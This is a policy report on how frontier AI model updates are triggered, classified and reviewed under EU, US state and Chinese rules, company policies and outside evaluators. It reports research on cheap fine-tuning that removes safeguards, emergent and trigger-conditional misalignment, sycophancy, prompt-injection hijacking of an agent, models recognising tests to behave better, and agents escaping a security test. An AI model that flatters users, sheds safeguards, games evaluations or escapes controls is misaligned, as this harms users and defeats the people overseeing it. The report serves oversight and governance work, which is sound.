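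OpenAI watched the results for two days and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly contradicted the company's model specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

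OpenAI then said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It now promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These changes address the specific failures well, but OpenAI still decides whether a qualitative concern is serious enough to stop a release.

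### Small amounts of training with large effects

Researchers have tested small updates by fine-tuning models, or training them further on a small set of examples. The early evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful request. Ten other examples, which were not openly harmful but taught the model to put obedience first, had a similar effect on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. Ordinary training data also weakened the models' safeguards, though less.

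Later work found a stronger effect from harmless data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started with two versions of Llama 3 that had refused every harmful test request. After training on 100 harmless examples, one complied with 59.6 percent of the requests and the other with 85.7 percent. Their scores on two tests of ordinary abilities fell much less, so a developer who checked only those scores could have missed the loss of safety.

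Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behaviour on subjects absent from the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including advice that would lead users to electrocute themselves. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset contained 6,000 examples. Bad advice in any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while good advice did not. The amount of training was about the same, so the content must have made the difference. Rewarding another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for wrong answers had a similar effect.

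The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make such advice more likely. The model then shows more of their other behaviour too. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The pattern was already more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although behavioural tests found no misalignment at that level. Checking for the pattern could eventually give reviewers an early warning, but other researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects.

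### How reliable are these results?

Training causes much more misalignment in some models than in others. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and a study by Dickson that found a rate well under 1 percent.

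Minor features of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this apparent repair came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers removed that difference, they could make the models misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had repaired GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, and it is unclear whether their result depended on a similar detail.

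A repaired model may also misbehave in situations the tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. With system instructions to format its answers like computer code, the rate rose to 22.3 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2 percent under the same instructions. Some models still misbehaved in response to such cues after training on 10,000 helpful examples.

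In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Most of these experiments used data that the researchers chose because it might cause harm. The results show that small updates can have large effects, but a regulator can't infer from them how often ordinary updates do. To estimate that, researchers would need a representative sample of real updates and access to the model before and after each one.

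### Evidence that many updates are harmless

The best evidence that fine-tuning often changes little comes from control experiments. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. As a control for 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same questions with good answers. They tested the models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on 3,202 items. The models trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misalignment.

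This seems to conflict with the Llama 3 experiment, in which harmless data was enough to break a model's safeguards. The training methods may explain part of the difference, since Domingues and colleagues trained a small add-on, while the Llama 3 researchers adjusted all of the model's weights. The Llama 3 researchers also measured only compliance with harmful requests. If the training method matters this much, the number of training examples is an especially poor measure of risk.

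Behavioural tests can also detect many bad updates. Wang and colleagues needed only 44 questions to identify the models they had trained on bad advice. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o before its release, and a test for sycophancy would probably have confirmed it.

Tests work well when they include the situation that triggers the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves 22.3 percent of the time when asked for an answer formatted as code, and never otherwise. Twenty test questions that ask for this formatting would have a 99 percent chance of revealing the problem. But if only one question in a thousand asks for it, a test of 1,000 random questions would have about a 20 percent chance.

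A single overall score can also hide important differences. Domingues and colleagues found that two models with the same rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that safety scores could change substantially even when only the random numbers used in training differed. A developer therefore needs to repeat its tests before attributing a small change in the score to an update.

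### Gains without new training

Developers can make a system more capable, or more dangerous, without changing the model's weights. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a company can do this by adding scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps. The company may increase the risk unintentionally, since the same improvement can help both legitimate users and attackers. The developer of the original model is also unlikely to predict every modification its customers make.

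Extra computation can have a similar effect. CFG, a think tank, notes that releases from OpenAI and DeepSeek produced better answers by using more computation for each one. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of finding a way to break into a computer system, and can check whether each attempt has worked. If it makes one attempt, it will probably fail. If the developer lets it make 20 independent attempts, its chance of success is 88 percent:

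1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An attacker would find the model much more useful, even though the developer hasn't retrained it. The gain would usually be smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are rarely independent. It would also be smaller for tasks such as writing legal advice, where the model can't easily tell which attempt is right.

Changes to system instructions can also have large effects. OpenAI used new instructions to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy before restoring the old weights. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, instructions about formatting raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers more than fiftyfold.

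### Which measures can help sort updates?

A large amount of training compute, the computation used to train a model, is a reasonable trigger for more review because a large training run is likely to produce new abilities. But low compute is a poor reason to reduce review, since a small run can still remove safeguards, as the $0.20 experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. A threshold based on compute would also miss new tools, instructions and extra attempts, none of which require training.

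Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to risk. If a model gets much better at programming or biology, its developer has good reason to retest it for dangerous abilities in those fields. But a stable score doesn't show that the model is still safe. The version of GPT-4o trained on poisonous fish recipes was as accurate as the original on a standard test of truthfulness. Scores can also change for trivial reasons. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some of the code written by newer versions seemed to work less often because of its formatting, and it performed better once they corrected this.

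New tools and wider access are more practical triggers for review, because the developer knows about them before release and a regulator can check them easily. A new tool can let the model do more, and wider access increases the number of people who can misuse it or be harmed by it. Permission to fine-tune the model deserves particular attention, because customers could then remove its safeguards. The case for these triggers rests mostly on plausible mechanisms and examples, since none of this research measures how often new tools or wider access lead to harm.

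A trigger based on tools and access could have missed the GPT-4o update. The update went to existing ChatGPT users, and the main suspected cause of its problems was a change in training. The experiments with good and bad advice suggest that reviewers should look at what a developer trains the model to do, however short the training is. A rule could require new behavioural tests whenever a developer uses a new reward signal or a new kind of training data. It would have covered the GPT-4o update, but it would also cover most other updates that involve training. Developers would therefore need to automate many of the tests, and reviewers would have to use the results to decide which updates need a closer look.

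## What must developers do when they update a frontier model?

In the EU, California and, from 2027, New York, a company that significantly changes a frontier model has to publish a report on the model or update an existing one. The rules don't say exactly what makes a change significant, so the company usually decides. None of the three requires a regulator to approve the update before release.

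A hypothetical update helps show how the rules differ. A company sells a model called Version 5.0, which it trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Version 5.1 can also control a web browser to open pages, fill in forms and download files for the user. The company taught the model to do this by training it on 20,000 more examples, which took 3 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the original amount.

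### The EU: does the old justification still hold?

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. These rules are separate from the Act's rule on modified high-risk systems such as medical devices. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Version 5.0 took well over that number. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

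The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in more detail how a developer can do this. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

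Version 5.1 is not a new model in EU law. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says that any later training by the original developer belongs to the same model's lifecycle. The safety duties last for that whole lifecycle, so the developer must still check whether the update affects its earlier assessment.

Under the code, the developer writes a Model Report before first releasing a model. In it, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The code's examples include material changes in what the model can do because of further training, additional tools or more computation per answer.

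Version 5.1 has a new tool and further training. If the developer decides their effect is material, it must do a full risk assessment and finish the updated report before release. In the assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If the new tool is a browser, the developer might need to consider an attacker who hides instructions in a web page, or a user who wants to send thousands of fraudulent forms.

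The developer may reuse parts of the old assessment that are "still appropriate". Reuse is easy to justify for a list of hazards but much harder for test results, because retraining can change the model's answers on subjects unrelated to browsing.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets access to the updated report within five business days of the developer approving it. A developer that sends an interim report may delay this by up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Users could therefore have Version 5.1 for weeks before the AI Office sees the full assessment.

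### What counts as material?

The code's glossary does not define "materially". Suppose Version 5.0 completes 20 percent of a set of simulated fraud tasks and Version 5.1 completes 24 percent. If the set has 100 tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it has 10,000, the increase is almost certainly real, but the developer still has to decide whether four percentage points matter. One developer might say the increase is within the safety margin it allowed in the first assessment, while another might point out that the model now completes a fifth more tasks.

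If the developer decides the change is not material, it can release Version 5.1 without updating the report. Under the code, it must still run lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when it adds a tool, and widen the assessment if the results warrant it. It must also send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the report if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

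The Model Report also describes how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months. This looks a little like the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but it is only a forecast. The AI Office does not approve the planned changes or agree on pass marks for them.

### Models similar to one already assessed

The code reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with a reference model, and it must meet three conditions for a given risk:

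1. It doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. It knows of no difference in the model's abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

If a model qualifies for a given risk, its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release to evaluate that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report. These concessions save the developer work but reduce what outsiders learn about the model.

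Version 5.1 would probably not qualify, because a browser gives the model new ways to cause harm. An update that only made its answers shorter might qualify. The third condition is limited because it covers only differences the developer knows about. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update, so it could have met a condition like this without noticing the model's sycophancy.

Small increases could also add up. Any model that has been through the full assessment can be a reference model, provided the AI Office has its report and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A model released before the code came out in July 2025 can also serve, even without a full assessment. A developer that always used the previous version as the reference could therefore pass a long series of small increases, like the carmaker whose updates each lengthened the braking distance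 slightly. The AI Office could spot this only if someone compared the reports.

### When another company makes the change

Suppose a customer, instead of the developer, adds the browser and does the same training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Version 5.0, the threshold would be 10²⁶ operations. The customer used about 0.3 percent of that, so the provider's duties don't apply to it.

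A company above the threshold becomes the provider of a new model, but its duties cover only the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the law presumes the new model does too. The company must then notify the Commission and meet the extra safety duties, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains.

Customers often don't know how much compute went into a model. If they can't estimate it, the threshold for models with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Oddly, a customer that retrained Version 5.0 with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would then become a provider only if it couldn't estimate the original compute.

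The threshold of a third of the original compute is easy to apply but almost unrelated to the danger of small modifications. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples undid much of its safety training and used far less compute than that.

The Commission still has a reasonable case for a high threshold, since a low one could turn thousands of small businesses into regulated model providers. Williams and colleagues point out that these businesses may know too little about the underlying model to find or reduce the risks they create. They recommend requiring the original developer to limit the risks from modifications, and adding targeted duties for customers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The code partly covers the first recommendation by requiring signatories to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, taking into account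 how they release the model.

### California: "substantially modified"

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one.

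The basic report includes details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not have to list changes since the previous version, whereas a Model Report update under the EU code must include a changelog.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. One company might count every new tool, while another might count only changes that bring the model to a higher risk level. The first company would have to publish a report on Version 5.1, but the second might lawfully release the same update without one.

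A large developer must comply with its own framework or risk a civil penalty. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives the company a reason to write a vague test. Failing to file a promised report for a new tool is an obvious breach, whereas a breach of a promise to use expert judgement is much harder to prove. Publication helps a little, because critics can compare the companies' tests and embarrass the company with the weakest one.

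Earlier drafts of the law would have let the state's attorney general write rules on its key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. Officials therefore can't quickly set a common test if companies choose very different ones.

"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition would exclude an update that encouraged many users, one at a time, to stop taking their medication.

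If only the developer's own staff use Version 5.1, the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because "deploy" means making the model available to others. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. If the developer decides that Version 5.1 needs no new assessment, it may have nothing new to send.

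### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses the same words. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, and the developer's own framework again defines that term. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

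New York gives its regulator more control than California does. A developer that wants to send internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, while in California it only has to tell the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years or when the information in it changes. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so Version 5.1 would not normally trigger a renewal.

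The new office can also adopt rules to put the Act into practice, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. This may be the most important difference for updates, because the office could try to specify which changes are substantial, for instance by listing new tools that let a model act outside the chat window.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These audits don't depend on the developer deciding that an update was important, but an updated model could be in use for most of a year before the next audit.

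### China: filing the service

China requires more before release. Under measures from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The internet regulator's provincial office handles the application first, and its central office then reviews it. A company that builds a service on a model someone else has already filed can usually just register with the local office.

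For changes, the measures refer to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in 2022. A provider must update its filing within ten working days if the filed information changes, which includes the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and the provider's assessment of it. If Version 5.1 were a Chinese service, the browser might well change the description of the service, while the light retraining alone might change nothing in the filing. The provider makes that judgement first, as in California, but the regulator can check it against the existing filing. The 2023 measures don't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

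### The companies' own policies

The large developers had their own triggers before these laws existed, and some were more precise than the legal ones. In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after a sixfold increase in effective compute or every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

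Version 5.1 would fall far below both compute triggers, since it adds only a thousandth to the training compute. But its training would count towards the time limits. Anthropic measured changes from the last fully assessed model, which is a good way to stop small updates from adding up unnoticed.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework relied more on the kind of change. It covered significant new features, permission to fine-tune a model, and internal AI agents that were much more capable than earlier ones. A browser would probably have counted as a significant feature. The framework also covered small updates that made a model unexpectedly more capable, but a company has to test an update to find out whether it did.

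These policies are easier to change than laws. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and added Risk Reports that assess the company's overall risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes these reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

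Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore not be enforceable under California law. Anthropic has also called for a federal law requiring developers to update their published test results when they "substantially modify" a model. Congress would then need to define the same term.

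A company's own tests can still stop an update. Suppose Version 5.1 sometimes submitted forms without the user's permission in internal tests, and the company cancelled the release. It would not have to publish a transparency report in California, because the requirement only covers models that are released. Outsiders might therefore never hear about the updates a company stops, and they can't count the harmful ones its tests miss, so it is hard for them to judge how well the tests work.

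### Who decides in each scheme

| Scheme | Trigger | Who classifies the update | Who reviews it | Before or after release | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, original developer | A material change that undermines the old risk assessment | Developer | Developer, then the AI Office if it chooses | Assessment before, AI Office possibly after | Yes, but with no fixed deadline |
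| EU compute threshold, another company | More than a third of the original compute | The modifying company | The same company, supervised by the Commission | Before | Usually not |
| California | "Substantially modified" model | Developer, using its own framework | No required outside reviewer | Report before or at release | Only through periodic summaries |
| New York, from 2027 | "Substantially modified" model | Developer, unless the new office sets a test | No required outside reviewer | Report before or at release | Only through periodic summaries |
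| China | A change in the filed information | Provider | Internet regulator | Update to the filing within ten working days after the change | No |
| Company policies | More compute, elapsed time or new features | Developer | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Usually before | Sometimes |

FedRAMP avoids part of this problem with a default class, which requires a cloud provider to report any significant change it can't assign to another class. California, New York and the EU code have no such default for frontier models. A developer that honestly can't decide whether Version 5.1 is "substantially modified" can release it without a report.

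Regulators could instead presume that the kinds of change most likely to matter, such as a new tool, a new reward signal or wider access, are substantial unless the developer records why a change isn't and keeps the test results. This would add little work for Version 5.1, because a careful developer would run those tests anyway. The developer would still make the first decision, but an inspector could later check it.

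METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, has published a sample safety framework that any developer may copy, with sections on similar models and on updating reports. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* recommends standard public documentation for every model change. New York's new office could use such records to compare how several companies had classified the same kind of update before writing its own definition.

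## Who could review frontier model updates, and what should they examine?

A reviewer of frontier model updates would need the legal power to stop an unsafe update, enough access to find the danger and enough specialists to keep up with the releases. No organisation has all three yet. The EU's AI Office has the legal power. The British and American testing institutes have specialists, but they depend on the developers' consent. The outside evaluators that OpenAI agreed to let in during late 2026 get unusually close access, but they have no announced power to stop a release.

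### Government reviewers

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to being a central reviewer, because the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they covered the whole AI Act, so the number working on frontier models was much smaller. The office has no duty to examine an update before release.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. It is a research body inside the government and cannot make a developer hand over a model. Its U.S. counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor.

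Both institutes test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. Its specialists first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when they combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijack the agent, they took control in about half of their attempts. This is good evidence that government staff can find faults a developer has missed. However, CAISI did this testing on the released version, even though it had early access to the product, so the flaws had already reached users.

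### Reviewers nearer the developer

The developer's own safety staff could serve as local reviewers. They can watch a model during training and usually know it better than any outsider. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment complements these teams and is especially valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability or relies on a new kind of safeguard.

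Safety staff work for the company that wants to release the update, so they face the same difficulty as Boeing's authorised employees. In 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. The firings don't prove retaliation, but they could make the remaining staff more reluctant to oppose a release.

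Private auditors have a different conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would get employee-like access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. A harsh report could put that arrangement at risk.

Specialist evaluators such as METR have fewer commercial ties but are not fully independent either. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and Robin Bloomfield, who works on safety cases, told NPR that people with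 the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Banning every connection would leave very few competent reviewers, so it seems better to disclose the ties and have several evaluators check the same claims.

Evaluators also work on the developer's schedule. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. According to the standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

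Two California bills would give private reviewers a more formal role. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and its original version would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow conflict-of-interest rules. In their 2025 versions, neither bill required an outside review of each update. A certificate that protects a developer in court needs a clear rule for when it lapses. Otherwise, a company could get one version of a model certified and rely on that certificate through a year of retraining.

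### The September pledges and the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same with "employee-like access".

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set out what such access should involve. OpenAI then published its own principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one was that a developer should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, if the developer has a deadline.

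On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Working with an auditor or evaluator could mean anything from one short audit to a permanent team, so the value of that pledge depends on the terms each company negotiates.

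### OpenAI's November agreements

The most detailed terms so far accompanied OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. OpenAI chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research: six people for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR: an assessment of misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with another assessment of its monitoring system planned.
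- Transluce: six weeks from early December, to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how the developer scores its work.
- Goodfire: analysis of models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The published terms for the other partners fall between OpenAI's earlier practice and the forum's conditions.

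| The forum's condition | What OpenAI agreed to | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends | Mostly |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Four organisations, each with its own subject | Yes |
| Public findings and evidence, with redactions only for critical interests such as security and privacy | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses | Partly |
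| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms list no protection from lawsuits | Partly |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models and records, and for Apollo, substantive conversations only with approved staff | No |

OpenAI says the assessors get "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which is fair compared with earlier access. In a pilot from July to August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, where staff accompanied them and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not reveal what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s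 AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

Under the November terms, Transluce and Apollo may say publicly how redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the board's safety committee will receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI may not withhold data from Apollo just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These are improvements because readers can at least judge how much the evaluators could not see.

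The critics' main complaint is that this isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks conversations with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

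OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord. But the critics are right that the assessors lack employee-like access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it plans a broader assessment in early 2027. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December Apollo was also calling its terms too narrow, and that its head of research complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

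These pilots could find serious problems, but they fall well short of staged review. The assessors examine particular models over particular periods, and OpenAI has not committed to waiting for their agreement before it releases an update.

### Two models for mandatory review

Mandatory review of AI model updates could follow the approach used for aircraft modifications, which Williams and colleagues include among their case studies. It would borrow the FAA's split between field approvals and supplemental type certificates, sorting modifications into tiers whether the original developer or a customer made them. The lowest tier might need only a record, but a modification that gave a model dangerous new abilities would need central approval.

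Williams and colleagues are more cautious about how many companies to include. They would start with voluntary guidance. They also recommend targeted duties for some customers, which might include testing the modified model for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. If the law relied on the original developer alone, the developer might forbid harmless modifications to protect itself, and the regulator might be unable to intervene directly when the developer's safeguards failed.

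*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation, in which a company cannot market a product, or sometimes even develop it, without a regulator's permission. The proposal adapts the FAA's process for new aircraft to AI models above a threshold of training compute:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts how its abilities will develop and shows that its security is adequate. The regulator then decides whether to authorise training.
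2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the developer may deploy it and the safety measures it must maintain.

Because each requirement has its own experiments, the regulator could review only the requirements that an update affects. For example, a developer that added a web browser might repeat the tests for fraud and cyberattacks but reuse its evidence that nobody could steal the model. This would work well for changes to security or access. It would save much less work after retraining, because nobody can reliably tell which of the model's behaviours have changed.

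### Can anyone define the classes?

Both schemes assume that a regulator can sort changes by risk before knowing all their effects. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a complete list of requirements is hard to write and that a compute threshold may be a poor filter. The fine-tuning experiments support the concern about the threshold.

The kind of change is a more useful guide than compute to when a model needs review. UK AISI suggests retesting a model after significant updates, such as new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field, longer inputs, or permission for customers to fine-tune it. It also suggests testing when a model surpasses the previous best on general benchmarks, and when outsiders invent something that makes existing models more capable. In that last case, the risk can rise without any update from the developer, so a scheme that reviews only updates would miss it.

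These triggers resemble the changelog study's tiers, but most of them are facts an inspector can check. They only determine who reviews a change, and the reviewer still has to find any danger in it.

### Are the reviewers good enough?

Outside evaluators have found problems that developers missed, but their methods are still weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the settings tested. Testing several agents together is harder still, because their interactions add more sources of variation.

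Models may also recognise tests and behave better during them. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. An evaluator who runs 200 tests would expect one failure instead of ten, and would have about a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

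Mallen thinks researchers have fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to serve any very long-term goal beyond the task. Evaluators can look for signs that a model has recognised a test if they can read its unedited reasoning, as Transluce can under its agreement. This supports giving evaluators deeper access more than it supports abandoning tests.

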